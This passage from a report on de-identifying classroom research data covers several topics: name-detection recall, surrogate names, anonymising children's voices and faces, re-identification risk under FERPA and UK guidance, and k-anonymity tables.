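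Contracts can limit what an AI company does with the transcripts it receives. Zhou and colleagues sent their redacted transcripts through a Cornell University gateway that stores nothing and does not allow the provider to train on the data. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini only for comparison and under a data use agreement, which limits what the recipient may do with the data. These precautions are sensible, but the company still receives the text, and the university has to trust it to follow the terms.

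*Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* recommends training GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, for this task because it is accurate and cheap. A team training it on its own lessons would have to upload examples with the real names marked, which is about the most revealing form the data can take.

Local software avoids the problem. Zhang and colleagues ran their system on one powerful laptop. Training took roughly four hours, and each session then took about 11 seconds to process. A university that can afford to record lessons can probably afford this setup. But it also has to consider transcription, because a commercial transcription company will have heard every name before de-identification begins.

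### How many identifiers a recall of 0.977 leaves behind

For the MTM transcripts, Kizilcec and colleagues used two small models of the same kinds that Zhang and colleagues used in their first stage. On 100 test sessions, they report a precision of 0.912 and a recall of 0.977, which means the software missed about 23 of every 1,000 identifiers. They also report an F1 of 0.953, but that precision and recall give about 0.94.

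Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, point out that one can count either missed identifiers or documents with at least one miss. The second count is always less flattering when documents contain several identifiers. If a tool finds each identifier with probability *r*, and a session contains *n* of them, the chance that it misses at least one is

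1 − *r*^*n*

Zhang and colleagues' 100 long test sessions had 1,445 turns containing PII, so *n* is roughly 14 per session. With *r* = 0.977, about 28% of such sessions would keep at least one identifier (1 − 0.977^14 ≈ 0.28). The 100 short sessions had 165 such turns, or 1.65 each, so about 4% of those would keep at least one.

The published MTM sessions are probably closer to the short test sessions, since they average 389 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 5,100 for the test sessions overall. If 4% of the 4,654 sessions still contained a real identifier, that would be about 190 sessions.

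This difference in length may also affect precision. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a very similar detector had nearly the same recall on short and long sessions, but its precision was 0.714 on short sessions and 0.878 on long ones. If precision was as low on MTM's sessions as on the short ones, more than a quarter of the details the software replaced may have been harmless.

The calculation rests on three assumptions:

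- Each turn with PII contains one identifier. Some contain two or more, so the true risk could be higher.
- Every session has the average number. In fact 39 of the 100 short sessions had no PII at all, which makes the share of affected sessions lower.
- Misses are independent. They actually cluster, because a model that fails to recognise a name once tends to fail again. In one dialogue, Zhang and colleagues found that a model had missed the same name 10 times out of 56. Clustering means fewer affected sessions, but more exposure for the child concerned.

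In a classroom, *n* could be much larger. If a teacher and pupils used 50 names in an hour, a tool with the same recall would miss at least one in about 69% of lessons. An outsider often can't identify anyone from a single first name, and Ford and colleagues consider re-identification from one such miss unlikely. A missed first name matters more when the tool has also missed the teacher's surname or the school.

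### Replacing real names with false ones

Many tools replace each identifier with a label such as "[NAME]", which makes any identifier they miss easy to spot. If "Theo" is the only name left in a transcript full of labels, readers can tell that it is real. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* makes this point about medical notes.

Surrogate replacement swaps identifying details for realistic false ones. Pascal becomes Victor, Maya becomes Aisha, and the birthday moves to another date. If the software misses the name Theo, a stranger has no obvious way to tell that it is real and the others are not. Kizilcec and colleagues chose surrogates for MTM partly for this reason and partly because they keep the dialogue natural.

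The evidence on how well this works comes mostly from hospitals. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which surrogates kept human readers from spotting about 70% of the identifiers that software had missed, but an attacker using machine learning exposed about two thirds of them. In this kind of attack, someone marks the names in part of the released text, trains a detector on them, and looks for names the detector misses, because the original software probably missed them too.

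Surrogates also fail when the software replaces a name consistently but misses it once. If the teacher addresses "Victor" thirteen times and "Pascal" once, and the same pupil answers each time, the reader learns that the pupil's real name is Pascal. To prevent this, Osborne and colleagues tested software that keeps the previous false name half the time and otherwise draws a new one at each mention, so a single real name doesn't stand out among several false ones.

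In a simulation on hospital records with an average of 388 critical identifiers each, when the detector missed one identifier in a thousand, 27.1% of documents revealed a real identifier under consistent replacement, compared with 0.1% under the varied method. The missed identifiers remain in the text under both methods, but the varied method makes it harder for a reader to tell which ones are real.

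Replacing a child's name with a different one at each mention would make a lesson transcript harder to study. Researchers often want to know whom the teacher calls on and how often, and they could not work this out from the dialogue if Pascal were Victor in one line and Ben in the next. Codes in the speaker column would still show who answered. A team willing to maintain two versions could publish the one with varied names and keep the one with consistent names on a secure server.

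The choice of false names also matters. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a hospital system that matches false names to the patient's gender but not to ethnicity. In a class with many Vietnamese pupils, a missed "Nguyen" would stand out if all the false names were English. False names can't hide a missed real name from someone who has the class list, because that person can search the transcript for the names on it.

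Replacing identifying details with realistic substitutes, known as surrogates, can introduce mathematical errors that are hard to notice. Suppose a pupil called Pascal correctly answers "3/12" and the software mistakes this for a date. If it substitutes "[DATE]", a researcher can see that something is missing. If it substitutes "5/21", Pascal appears to have got an easy question wrong, and nothing in the transcript shows that his answer was changed. A careless replacement can also reveal a name. If the software renames Pascal "Victor" and changes "Pascal's triangle" to "Victor's triangle", anyone who knows the mathematics can work out Victor's real name.

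### Family events and other details without names

In Maya's explanation, a father fell from a fire station roof on a Sunday and went to hospital. All these steps leave it unchanged because it contains no name, address or number. But most people in a small town would know whose father it was, and a local newspaper might have reported the accident.

Ford and colleagues describe similar details in medical notes, such as a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. They also report a study that looked for revealing context in a year of discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals. Some details, such as a divorce or the ages of a patient's children, would not identify anyone on their own. The risk grew when researchers linked several records from the same patient, as they would link transcripts if they followed a class for a year. Members of the public who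 discussed the study thought children's ages were too detailed to share unless the research needed them.

Osborne and colleagues' software has no replacement for such passages. Their paper gives "governor's wife" and unusual accidents as examples, and says that people must redact them by hand. A language model could probably flag many of them if told to look for family events, illnesses and trouble with the police, but the PII tests described here did not measure this.

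Deleting Maya's whole turn would also remove the reason for the missing homework, which a researcher may want. An editor could write "My dad had an accident and we were at the hospital" instead. This is much less distinctive, but it may still identify her when combined with details such as her age and school. It is also still private information about her family. If the study is about fractions, cutting the turn is probably better.

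### Checking by hand and recording errors

Somebody therefore has to read at least part of the text. Ocumpaugh and colleagues suggest automated tools followed by human checking, and the Stanford system also includes manual checks. Reading everything is safer but slow. In *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (2008), Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues described de-identification by hand as prone to error and prohibitively expensive for large collections.

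Checkers need to read whole transcripts, including the parts the software did not flag. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, which would catch false alarms but not names that the first stage missed. Checkers also need to see the original text with the flagged details highlighted, because replacing those details with surrogates would hide any missed ones from checkers as well as from other readers.

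A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many identifiers a tool misses. In 20 sessions with 14 identifiers each, a tool that matched its published recall of 0.977 would miss about six of the 280. A checker might easily find three or ten misses by chance, and so could not tell whether the tool was doing better or worse than its published recall. The checker would still see what kinds of name the tool misses.

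For each error, the team should record the words involved, the type of identifier, whether the tool missed it or raised a false alarm, and what the team changed. It should then search the whole collection for every missed name, since a name missed once is likely to have been missed elsewhere. Because the record lists real names, it needs the same protection as the raw transcripts and an early deletion date.

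### What changes in a whole-class transcript

MathEd-PII, MTM and the two-stage system all used data from online mathematics tutoring, where one pupil typically talks or types to one tutor. A classroom lesson has perhaps 25 pupils, who interrupt each other and talk about children in other classes. Transcribers who don't know the class may also spell names by sound, writing "Shivaun" for "Siobhan".

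Studies of whole classes have not yet measured how many identifiers a de-identification tool would miss in what people said. For *PeerMathDial* (2026), researchers transcribed middle school mathematics lessons and small-group work with Otter AI, a commercial service, then matched the speaker labels to pupils by hand. Chrzan and colleagues also matched speakers to names, but neither team measured what a tool would miss.

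Wang and Demszky (2024) describe Edu-ConvoKit in *An Open-Source Library for Education Conversation Data*. The software takes a list of names, such as the class roster, and replaces each one wherever it occurs. It can match several versions of a pupil's name, and it does not treat "Johnson" as a match for "John". They applied the library to two collections of classroom transcripts but give no recall or precision for the name replacement. They warn that methods that work without known names have high rates of both missed names and false matches.

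Knowing the names in advance seems to help a great deal. Ford and colleagues describe a London hospital system that searches each record for the patient's own name, with 98% precision and recall. They also describe an Australian system that removed every patient name in its test. Schools could use their rosters in the same way, but tutoring companies may not have a roster for a pupil's wider class.

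A roster search would find Pascal and Maya but miss Theo, who goes to another school. It would also wrongly flag "Pascal's triangle". The best method for a lesson is therefore probably to combine a roster search that includes nicknames and likely misspellings with a name detector for everyone else, a check of each match in context, and a human reader for stories like Maya's. The roster should include children whose families refused, since their classmates and teacher will still say their names. If the researchers aren't allowed to hold those names, the school could run the search itself before sharing the transcripts.

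## Disguising voices and faces

Removing all names from a transcript does little to protect a child if the accompanying recording has their real voice. Classmates would recognise it, and software might match it to a clip on a parent's social media page. Voice anonymisation makes the speaker sound like someone else without changing the words. Any names spoken in the recording remain, so researchers have to silence or replace them separately.

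### Taking a voice apart and rebuilding it

Most current methods split speech into parts, swap the part that identifies the speaker, and generate new sound. Tushar, Miao and Tong (2026), in *Child-Centric Voice Anonymization in Single and Multi-Speaker Speech*, use a typical design:

1. A content encoder turns the recording into a series of numbers that represent the speech sounds, and so the words.
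2. A pitch tracker records how the voice rises and falls.
3. A third program computes a speaker embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that EDSI uses to tell pupils apart.
4. The system discards the child's embedding and substitutes one from another voice, which may be real or artificial.
5. A vocoder, a program that generates sound from such descriptions, combines the content, the pitch and the new embedding into a new recording.

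If Maya says "three twelfths", the new recording should contain the same words with the same melody in a different voice. But the content numbers can carry some of her accent and pronunciation, and this design passes on her pitch unchanged.

Simple distortion is much cruder. The best-known version uses the McAdams coefficient, which Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe in their account of the third VoicePrivacy Challenge, a competition for voice anonymisation held in 2024. The software finds the resonances that give a voice its character and expresses the frequency of each as an angle φ between 0 and π. It then replaces φ with

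φ^α

where α is a random number between 0.5 and 0.9, drawn afresh for each utterance. In a recording with 16,000 samples per second, an angle of 1 is about 2,550 Hz and stays where it is. A resonance at 1,270 Hz has an angle of 0.5. With α = 0.7 the angle becomes 0.62, which moves the resonance up to about 1,570 Hz. Resonances above 2,550 Hz move down.

This method needs no training data and very little computing power. But it preserves the speaker's timing, phrasing and most of their intonation, and the result is still recognisable as a distorted version of the original voice.

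### Reading the two error rates

Researchers usually test privacy with speaker-matching software, which gives each pair of recordings a similarity score. Pairs that score above a chosen threshold count as the same person. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches but fewer missed ones. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false-match and missed-match rates are equal. A higher EER means better privacy, and at 50% the software does no better than guessing.

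For example, in one test on undisguised recordings from MyST, a collection of American children's speech, the software had an EER of 5.0%. At the EER threshold, it missed 5 of every 100 pairs of recordings from the same child and wrongly matched 5 of every 100 pairs from different children. After one kind of disguise, the EER was 44.4%, so the software got about 44 of every 100 pairs of each type wrong.

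An EER is not the share of children whom someone could identify. Suppose a stranger has one recording and voice samples from all 25 pupils in a class. At an EER of 5%, the software would match the right child 95% of the time and would wrongly match about one other child. At 44.4%, it would match the right child 56% of the time and would wrongly match about eleven others. The second result is of little use by itself but could help someone who had other clues. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues also warn that an EER is an average, so a few people may remain easy to recognise even when it is high.

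The usual measure of damage to the recording is the word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If Pascal says "I got three twelfths" and a speech recogniser writes "I got free twelve", two of the four words are wrong and the WER is 50%. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100%. Recognisers also make mistakes on undisguised speech, so the effect of the disguise is measured by how much the WER rises from the original recording to the disguised one.

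### Adult methods on children's voices

Developers train and test nearly all voice anonymisation methods on adult speech. In *Children's Voice Privacy* (2025), Kulkarni, Teixeira and colleagues applied six existing methods to children's speech. Their test on the MyST corpus used 1,000 utterances from 50 pupils in grades 3 to 5 talking to a virtual science tutor.

| Method | How it works | EER | WER |
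|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original recording | 5.0% | 13.4% |
| McAdams | Shifts the resonances of the voice | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | Replaces each slice of sound with similar slices from another speaker | 28.5% | 22.3% |
| Nearest neighbours with rhythm | Also changes the speaker's rhythm | 30.3% | 24.6% |
| Audio codec | Converts speech to a digital code and regenerates it in another voice | 44.4% | 24.4% |
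| Phonetic transcription | Writes out the speech sounds, then synthesises them in an artificial voice | 46.5% | 59.2% |
| Recogniser features | Passes compressed speech features and the original pitch to another voice | 47.8% | 27.4% |

The strongest methods hid children's voices about as well as adults' in the same kind of test, but they distorted the children's words far more. On adult audiobooks, no method raised the word error rate by more than about four percentage points. On MyST, the average increase was 17 points. Kulkarni and colleagues consider the codec the best compromise, but even with it, the recogniser's errors rose from roughly one word in seven to one in four.

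The phonetic method must assign one speech sound to each point, so when its adult-trained recogniser misidentifies a child's speech sound, the artificial voice pronounces the mistake clearly. If a pupil says "thirteen" and the artificial voice produces "thirty", nothing in the new recording shows that the pupil's answer was different. The error is as hard to notice as a false date that replaces a correct fraction in a transcript. Training a speech recogniser on this audio paired with the original transcript would also teach it to transcribe the sound "thirty" as "thirteen".

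Human listeners can often follow speech that confuses software, so some of the measured damage may be smaller for them. But some methods make children sound like adults. Kulkarni and colleagues asked 12 listeners to judge the age of the speakers in a few samples. The listeners took 73% of the codec's output for adult speech, and 90% to 95% of the output of the other methods that convert children's voices to adult ones. With McAdams distortion the figure was 13%, about the same as for the original recordings. Adult-sounding recordings may be good enough for studying who talks and for how long, but they are poor material for training software to recognise children, which is one of the main reasons to share the sound.

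Results were worse for children who were not native speakers of English. In recordings of Mandarin-speaking children aged 6 to 10 reading English, the codec raised the WER from 25% to 53%. The test involved very few children, so the exact figures are uncertain. For Icelandic children of the same ages, the WER rose from 11% to 87%, probably because parts of the system had been trained only on English. An American class with many English learners would probably lose the most speech from those pupils, who are already scarce in the training data.

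### A system adapted to children

Tushar and colleagues tried to fix both problems by retraining the content encoder and the vocoder on MyST and replacing the adult voices in step 4 with 16 artificial childlike ones. Artificial voices also avoid making one real child appear to say what another said, an ethical concern that Kulkarni and colleagues raise about child-to-child conversion.

On MyST test recordings, the adapted system had an equal error rate of 45.1%. Its word error rate was 16.6%, compared with 14.6% for the original speech. Thirteen listeners also found that its output sounded more consistently like a child. The two-point rise in word error rate is small enough that the disguised speech could still be useful for many purposes.

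Most of that success came without retraining. The unadapted system had an EER of 43.8% and a WER of 17.3%. Retraining only the encoder or only the vocoder made both figures worse, presumably because the two no longer fitted together. For the Mandarin-speaking children, the fully adapted system had a slightly higher WER than the unadapted one. In the younger group, the adapted system's WER was 43%, compared with 27% for the original recordings. Adapting a system to American children's speech may therefore do little for classmates with other accents.

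The adapted system's EER of 45.1% can't be read as a small improvement on the codec's 44.4%, because the two studies tested privacy differently. Such differences can change the EER considerably. On MyST, McAdams distortion had an EER of 23.4% in Kulkarni and colleagues' test and 42.1% in Tushar and colleagues' test. The method was the same, so most of the difference must come from the choice of recordings and the way each team simulated an attack.

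### When two people speak at once

All these results come from recordings of one child at a time. In a lesson, the software first has to separate the voice it will disguise from everyone else's. This step, called target speaker extraction, uses a short sample of the person's voice to pick out their speech. The software then disguises that speech and adds it back to the rest of the recording.

*Target Speaker Anonymization in Multi-Speaker Recordings* (Tomashenko, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,500 artificial mixtures of two adults reading audiobooks. The combined transcription error for both speakers rose from 5.0% to 14.6% with the better extraction software and to 17.8% with the other. Much of the increase came from the second speaker's words leaking into the extracted track, where they counted as extra words. Leaks in the other direction are a privacy problem, because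 traces of the first speaker's real voice can stay in the undisguised part of the recording.

Two children are much harder to separate than two adults. Tushar and colleagues mixed pairs of speakers in five-second clips, with different amounts of overlap, and measured the WER of the disguised speaker:

| Pair | WER with no overlap | Range across all amounts of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two adults | 19% | 14% to 22% |
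| A child and an adult | 43% | 39% to 55% |
| Two children | 62% | 54% to 82% |

For two children the word error rate was very high even when they took turns, so overlapping speech cannot be the main cause. The extraction software was trained on adult voices and evidently did poorly at separating children's high voices. Each condition had only 50 clips, and the reference transcripts came from another AI model, but a check against transcripts of the original recordings gave a similar range of 59% to 71%. The method protected privacy better than it kept speech intelligible, but disguised recordings are of little use if more than half the words are wrong.

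A classroom might have 25 such voices. Extraction also needs a voice sample from the child to be disguised, which researchers do not have for children whose families refused. It would be more practical to disguise every pupil's voice, one turn at a time, and leave out passages in which pupils talk over each other. Processing each microphone's track before merging the tracks would probably help too, since each table's microphone picks up that table's voices most clearly. The team would still lose some of the small-group talk that EDSI's experts wanted most.

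### How strong the simulated attacker was

An EER describes a disguise and an attack together. Researchers in this field distinguish attackers by how much they know and how much work they do:

| Attacker | Samples of the target's voice | Matching software | Child study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Undisguised | Trained on ordinary speech | Tushar and colleagues |
| Lazy-informed | Disguised with the same method | Trained on ordinary speech | Kulkarni and colleagues |
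| Semi-informed | Disguised with the same method | Retrained on disguised speech | None |

Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, call the ignorant attacker the weakest and say that resisting one is necessary but not sufficient. Such an attacker might compare a real recording of Maya from a school concert directly with a disguised voice from the dataset. Because only one recording has been disguised, even a good matching program will detect little resemblance. If the attacker first runs the concert recording through the same disguise, the two become easier to compare. This would take no special access, because Tushar and colleagues have published their code and trained models.

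The equal error rate (EER) can differ greatly depending on whether one or both of the recordings being compared are disguised. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pinhole Effect on Linkability and Dispersion in Speaker Anonymization*, measured an EER of about 49% for one system for adult speech when they compared original speech with disguised speech. The same system's EER was between 32% and 34% when both sides were disguised, under the VoicePrivacy Challenge's rules.

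Retraining the matching software helps an attacker even more. Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues tried to identify the speakers in disguised telephone calls between adults (*Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, 2026). With five utterances from each speaker, a lazy-informed attacker had an EER of 43.8%, very close to the codec's result on MyST. Retraining the same software on disguised speech lowered the EER to 18.7%. With 15 utterances and a better way of combining them, it was 7.0%.

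The phonetic method, one of those that Kulkarni and colleagues tried on children, has also been tested against a stronger attack. Their lazy-informed attacker had an EER of 46.9% against it on adult audiobooks, close to the 46.5% on MyST's recordings of children. In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025) attacked the same method on the same audiobook collection with retrained software. Given 16 samples of a speaker and one disguised utterance, they reached an EER of 13.1%. The two tests differed in other details, but it would be unwise to rely on the method's result with children.

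The organisers of the VoicePrivacy Challenge reached a similar conclusion about their own results. For *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), they invited teams to break seven of the stronger systems from 2024, again with adult audiobooks. The best attackers cut the EER by 25% to 44% relative to the organisers' standard attacker, or by 7 to 18 percentage points. The best disguises still had EERs above 25%, which the organisers call moderate protection. (Their later account of the 2024 challenge puts some of these results below 20% in its conclusion, but its own discussion of the same attacks gives 20% or more.)

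The best child results show an EER of about 45%. If attackers could make the same relative cuts to that figure, a 25% cut would leave an EER of about 34%, and a 44% cut would leave about 25%. The true figure for children could be lower, because the standard attacker in the challenge had already retrained its software on disguised speech and neither child study's attacker had. It could also be higher, because matching software trained on adults is less accurate with children's voices to begin with. Until someone runs a semi-informed attack on disguised children's speech, an EER of 45% is best read as an upper estimate of the protection.

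Pupils tend to speak in short turns, which also offers some protection. EDSI's system identified the right pupil for only 39% of utterances from undisguised audio alone. But someone who knows which turns belong to the same speaker can combine them, and a dataset that follows a child through the year contains hundreds of that child's turns.

### One new voice or many

A team can limit this by giving a child a different artificial voice in every utterance. Lee and colleagues found that varying the voice was safer than using a single shared one. Traces of the original speaker survive any disguise, and they are easier to detect when the new voice is always the same. Using many voices scattered those traces and raised the EER by about two percentage points in both systems they tested.

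Changing each pupil's voice from one sentence to the next would bring a modest gain in privacy but make a class discussion very hard to follow. Researchers could add codes to the transcript to track who is speaking, but an attacker could use the same codes to see which utterances to combine. The choice is similar to the one between consistent and varied false names in a transcript.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues take a different approach, which limits what any attacker can learn from the choice of the new voice. Their system transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read it out. To choose the voice, it scores each one in a public pool by its similarity *s* to the original, from −1 to 1, and picks one at random with a probability proportional to

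exp(ε*s* / 4)

The number ε, called the privacy budget, sets how much the original voice influences the choice. At ε = 0, every voice in the pool is equally likely. At ε = 1, the most similar voice possible is only about 1.6 times as likely as the least similar one, so the chosen voice reveals very little about the speaker. This is a form of differential privacy, which means that for any two speakers, the probability of any given result differs by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever software the attacker has.

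The guarantee holds for a whole series of recordings if the system makes the choice once per speaker and reuses it. However, it covers only the voice, and the system leaves the words unchanged. The system also depends on accurate transcription, so with children it would probably make the same kind of errors as the phonetic method.

### What rhythm, accent and wording give away

Replacing the speaker embedding does not hide all of a speaker's habits. People differ in how long they hold particular sounds, and many disguises preserve these durations exactly. Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi built an attack that used only the sequence of speech sounds and the length of each one. Its EER was 30.0% with one disguised utterance and 3.9% with eight. The attack needed no retraining on disguised speech, so the same software could be tried against any method that keeps the original timing.

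Those speakers were adults reading aloud, usually for much longer than a pupil's average turn of 1.7 seconds, and the attack used exact transcripts. Children's timing may also vary more from day to day. Changing the rhythm is possible, but on MyST it raised the EER of the nearest-neighbour method by less than two points. That test may understate the benefit, because the attack did not focus on rhythm.

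Accent can also survive disguise. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) reports that disguises protect speakers with some accents less well than others. If one child in a class has recently arrived from Nigeria, a classmate may recognise that child's disguised voice by its accent alone.

Removing these cues makes recordings less useful for research. *DiffAnon* (2026) explains that stronger disguises tend to flatten intonation and emotion, while preserving both better makes speakers easier to re-identify. The most private system in the 2024 challenge transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read it, which gave an EER of 49.5% and a WER of only 3.75% on adults. Software that recognised four emotions with 71% accuracy in the original speech was 31% accurate on the synthetic version, where guessing would give 25%. Such recordings would be useless for EDSI's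 planned emotion model, though a parent might see that as an advantage.

Even a perfect voice disguise doesn't hide the speaker's choice of words. In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026) also replaced speech with a synthetic reading of its transcript, which removed the original voice entirely. Their attacker still had an equal error rate (EER) of 34.8% on audiobooks, because each reader's book had a different vocabulary. The EER was 7.9% for one person reading an economics book from 1899. In spontaneous conversations the average was 45.9%, much closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

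That is reassuring for classrooms, where pupils talk spontaneously and often about the same problem. But speakers become easier to identify from their wording as the amount of text grows. In Garg and colleagues' study of telephone calls, the EER of an attack that used only the transcripts fell from 39.6% with five utterances to 28.2% with 15. What a pupil says can also identify her, whatever her style, for example if she describes her father's fall from the fire station roof.

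*Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues, 2025) countered attacks that identify speakers by their wording. A language model paraphrased the conversation before a synthetic voice read it out, and the attack then did little better than chance. A small model that runs on a local computer worked nearly as well as a commercial one, so the transcripts need not leave the university.

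Paraphrasing suits a customer service call better than a mathematics lesson. If a pupil says "you times the bottom by four, so the top has to too", her wording shows how she understands fractions. A model might change it to "multiply the numerator and denominator by four", which is correct but credits her with terms she may not know. Researchers could use paraphrased lessons to count topics or turns, but not to study how children reason.

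### Faces, clothes and posture

Video raises the same problem of hiding who a child is while keeping a record of what the child does. Researchers have three main ways to disguise people in a picture, and each suits a different kind of research.

| Method | Research it permits | What it loses | What can still identify a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring or covering the face | Raised hands, movement, use of materials, who works with whom | Expression, gaze, lip movements | Hair, clothes, build, seat, room |
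| Replacing the face with an artificial one | The same, plus expression and gaze if the copy is accurate | Subtle or brief expressions | Hair, clothes, build, seat, room |
| Drawing only an outline of the body's pose | Raised hands, posture, the teacher's movements | Faces, objects, writing on the board | Height, seat, distinctive movements |

Blurring is the simplest way to disguise a face, but a light blur leaves the face's shape and colouring visible, and recognition software trained on blurred faces can use details that people overlook. A solid box over the whole head removes more. Either method rules out research on facial expression, which is why one released set of videos of students' oral presentations leaves the faces unblurred.

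Face replacement is meant to avoid this loss. The software finds a face, estimates the expression and the direction of the head, and generates an artificial face that matches both. It works much like voice anonymisation and can introduce the same kind of hidden error. If a pupil frowns slightly at a problem and the artificial face looks calm, a researcher who studies confusion will record the wrong expression. Before relying on such footage, a team should label expressions in a sample of the original and altered video and check how often the labels agree. It should do this separately for children of different ages and skin colours, because face software is often less accurate for some groups.

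To make a pose outline, software locates joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists in each frame and saves only their positions, discarding the picture. A researcher can view the result as a moving stick figure. This should be enough to study how often pupils raise their hands or where the teacher walks. It would not show whether a pupil is writing or drawing, and the software is likely to misplace joints when children sit close together or behind desks. Even with the full picture, the best entry in the competition on classroom video scored only 0.77 out of 1 at spotting raised hands, so an outline may well do worse.

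The outline gives the most privacy of the three, but people who know the class may still recognise a child who uses a wheelchair or is a head taller than everyone else. Software can also recognise some people by the way they walk, though pupils who stay in their seats reveal less of this.

With the other two methods, a stranger can often learn more about a child from the rest of the picture than from the face. A sweatshirt may show the name of the school, and a wall display may list the pupils. A headscarf or a hearing aid can single out one child in a class and also reveals something about religion or health. Cropping the picture, covering the walls and replacing whole bodies with plain silhouettes would remove much of this information, but would also hide the materials that pupils are working with.

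Any method that has to find faces will miss some. At 25 frames per second, an hour of video has 90,000 frames. If the software found one pupil's face in 99.9% of them, 90 frames would still show her clearly. Misses are most likely when a child turns, bends down or covers part of her face. Replacing faces with artificial ones has an advantage here, because a stranger may not realise that a missed face is real, although someone who knows the child will recognise her immediately.

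Sound and picture can also undo each other's protection. If a disguised voice answers a question just as the pupil by the window lowers her hand, a viewer knows which voice is hers and can follow it through the rest of the lesson, even when she is off camera. A team that plans to release both should watch the finished video with the sound on, ideally alongside someone who knows the class.

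## Testing whether a child can still be identified

A research team can replace the names in a transcript, disguise the voices and blur the faces, and still publish enough to identify a child. Suppose a team is ready to release the data from Maya's class. The transcript calls her Aisha and marks her turns with the code P14. The same code appears in a table of each pupil's sex, home language, special education status and test score. A separate description of the study gives the school district and the month. No file contains her real name, but in the transcript she says that her father fell off the fire station roof. Many parents at the school will know whose father that was, and they can use the code to find her test score.

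### Checking the whole package

The team should therefore test all the files together. The experts whom Liu and colleagues interviewed warned that combining several kinds of data on the same people makes them easier to identify. A reasonable check has four steps:

1. Put together exactly what a recipient would get, including the documentation.
2. Count how many pupils share each combination of details in the tables.
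3. Ask someone who has never met the class to try to identify pupils, and ask someone who knows the class, such as its teacher, whom they recognise.
4. Record which details gave a pupil away, remove them or make them vaguer, and repeat the test.

The teacher should not see the test scores and survey answers during this check. Otherwise, a teacher who recognises P14 as Maya would also learn what she wrote about the lessons.

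The risk of identifying a child is cumulative, as the US Department of Education explained in the Federal Register when it revised the FERPA regulations (*Family Educational Rights and Privacy*, 2008). Anyone releasing coded pupil data has to consider everything they have released before, to any recipient, as well as public school directories, which can include addresses and dates of birth.

### Who might try

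A stranger starts with only the released files and public information. A data broker, a company that compiles and sells information about people, already has names, addresses and family members for millions of households. It has little interest in any one child, but might want to add test scores or disabilities to many profiles at once.

Classmates and their parents can recognise a child without searching for anything, because they know the children's voices, who sits where and what happened that term. The team often can't prevent this, so it should ask what they would learn from recognising a child. A classmate already knows who talks a lot in mathematics, but probably doesn't know their test scores.

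Some people fall between these groups. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists stalkers and estranged partners among possible intruders. A father whom a court has barred from seeing his daughter would know her voice and history, and might only want to find out which school she attends. To protect her, the team has to hide the school's identity as well as hers.

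### Three legal tests

Under FERPA, information is personally identifiable if a reasonable person in the school community could identify the pupil from it with reasonable certainty (eCFR, *What definitions apply to these regulations?*). The definition assumes that this person has no personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances.

In its Federal Register commentary, the department gives the example of a pupil suspended after being caught with a gun in class. If people at the school generally know who it was, the district cannot disclose the suspension, even if it leaves out the name and nobody else in town could identify the pupil. The same reasoning applies to Maya's father. If his accident was common knowledge at the school, the team has to remove or obscure any mention of it. If only the teacher and a few friends knew, their knowledge would not count.

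The pupils who heard Maya explain her missing homework arguably have personal knowledge of the circumstances, which would exclude them from FERPA's test. A transcript could therefore pass the test even though half the class would recognise her.

Removing every identifier on a fixed list, such as Kizilcec and colleagues', is a sensible start but does not guarantee compliance with FERPA. The US health privacy rules have a "safe harbor", a list of identifiers that an organisation can remove to meet the standard, but the Department of Education chose not to create one for schools.

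The UK regulator, the ICO, uses a "motivated intruder" test. The organisation must consider whether a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone would succeed using the internet, public records and AI chatbots. The intruder may also ask people who know more, so a journalist who rings a few parents about the fire station accident falls within the test. A lucky guess does not count as identification, because the intruder needs some certainty. The ICO's guidance has been under review since June 2025, when the UK changed its data protection law.

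The motivated intruder test is one way to apply the GDPR's broader standard, which the EU and the UK share. Data are personal if someone could identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the technology available. Data can therefore count as anonymous even if a small risk of identification remains. A person can be identifiable without a name if someone can single them out and treat them differently. A software company that recognised P14 as the same child in two datasets might be able to do this without learning that she is called Maya.

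### Counting pupils who share the same details

The team can test tables for k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers that occurs in it belongs to at least *k* people. If *k* is 1, at least one person has a unique combination. The ICO cites a National Health Service standard that requires a *k* of five for strong anonymisation. FERPA sets no minimum *k*.

Take an invented class of 28, described by sex, home language and whether the pupil receives special education:

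| Home language | Girls, no special education | Girls, special education | Boys, no special education | Boys, special education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Spanish | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Vietnamese | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Arabic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Combining gender, language and special education status singles out six of the 28 pupils, including the only Spanish-speaking boy in special education. None of these details identifies a pupil on its own, because there are 14 girls and 14 boys, five pupils receive special education, and at least two pupils speak each language.

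The team can merge categories or leave a column out:

| Details released | Unique pupils | Smallest group (*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, exact language, special education | 6 | 1 |
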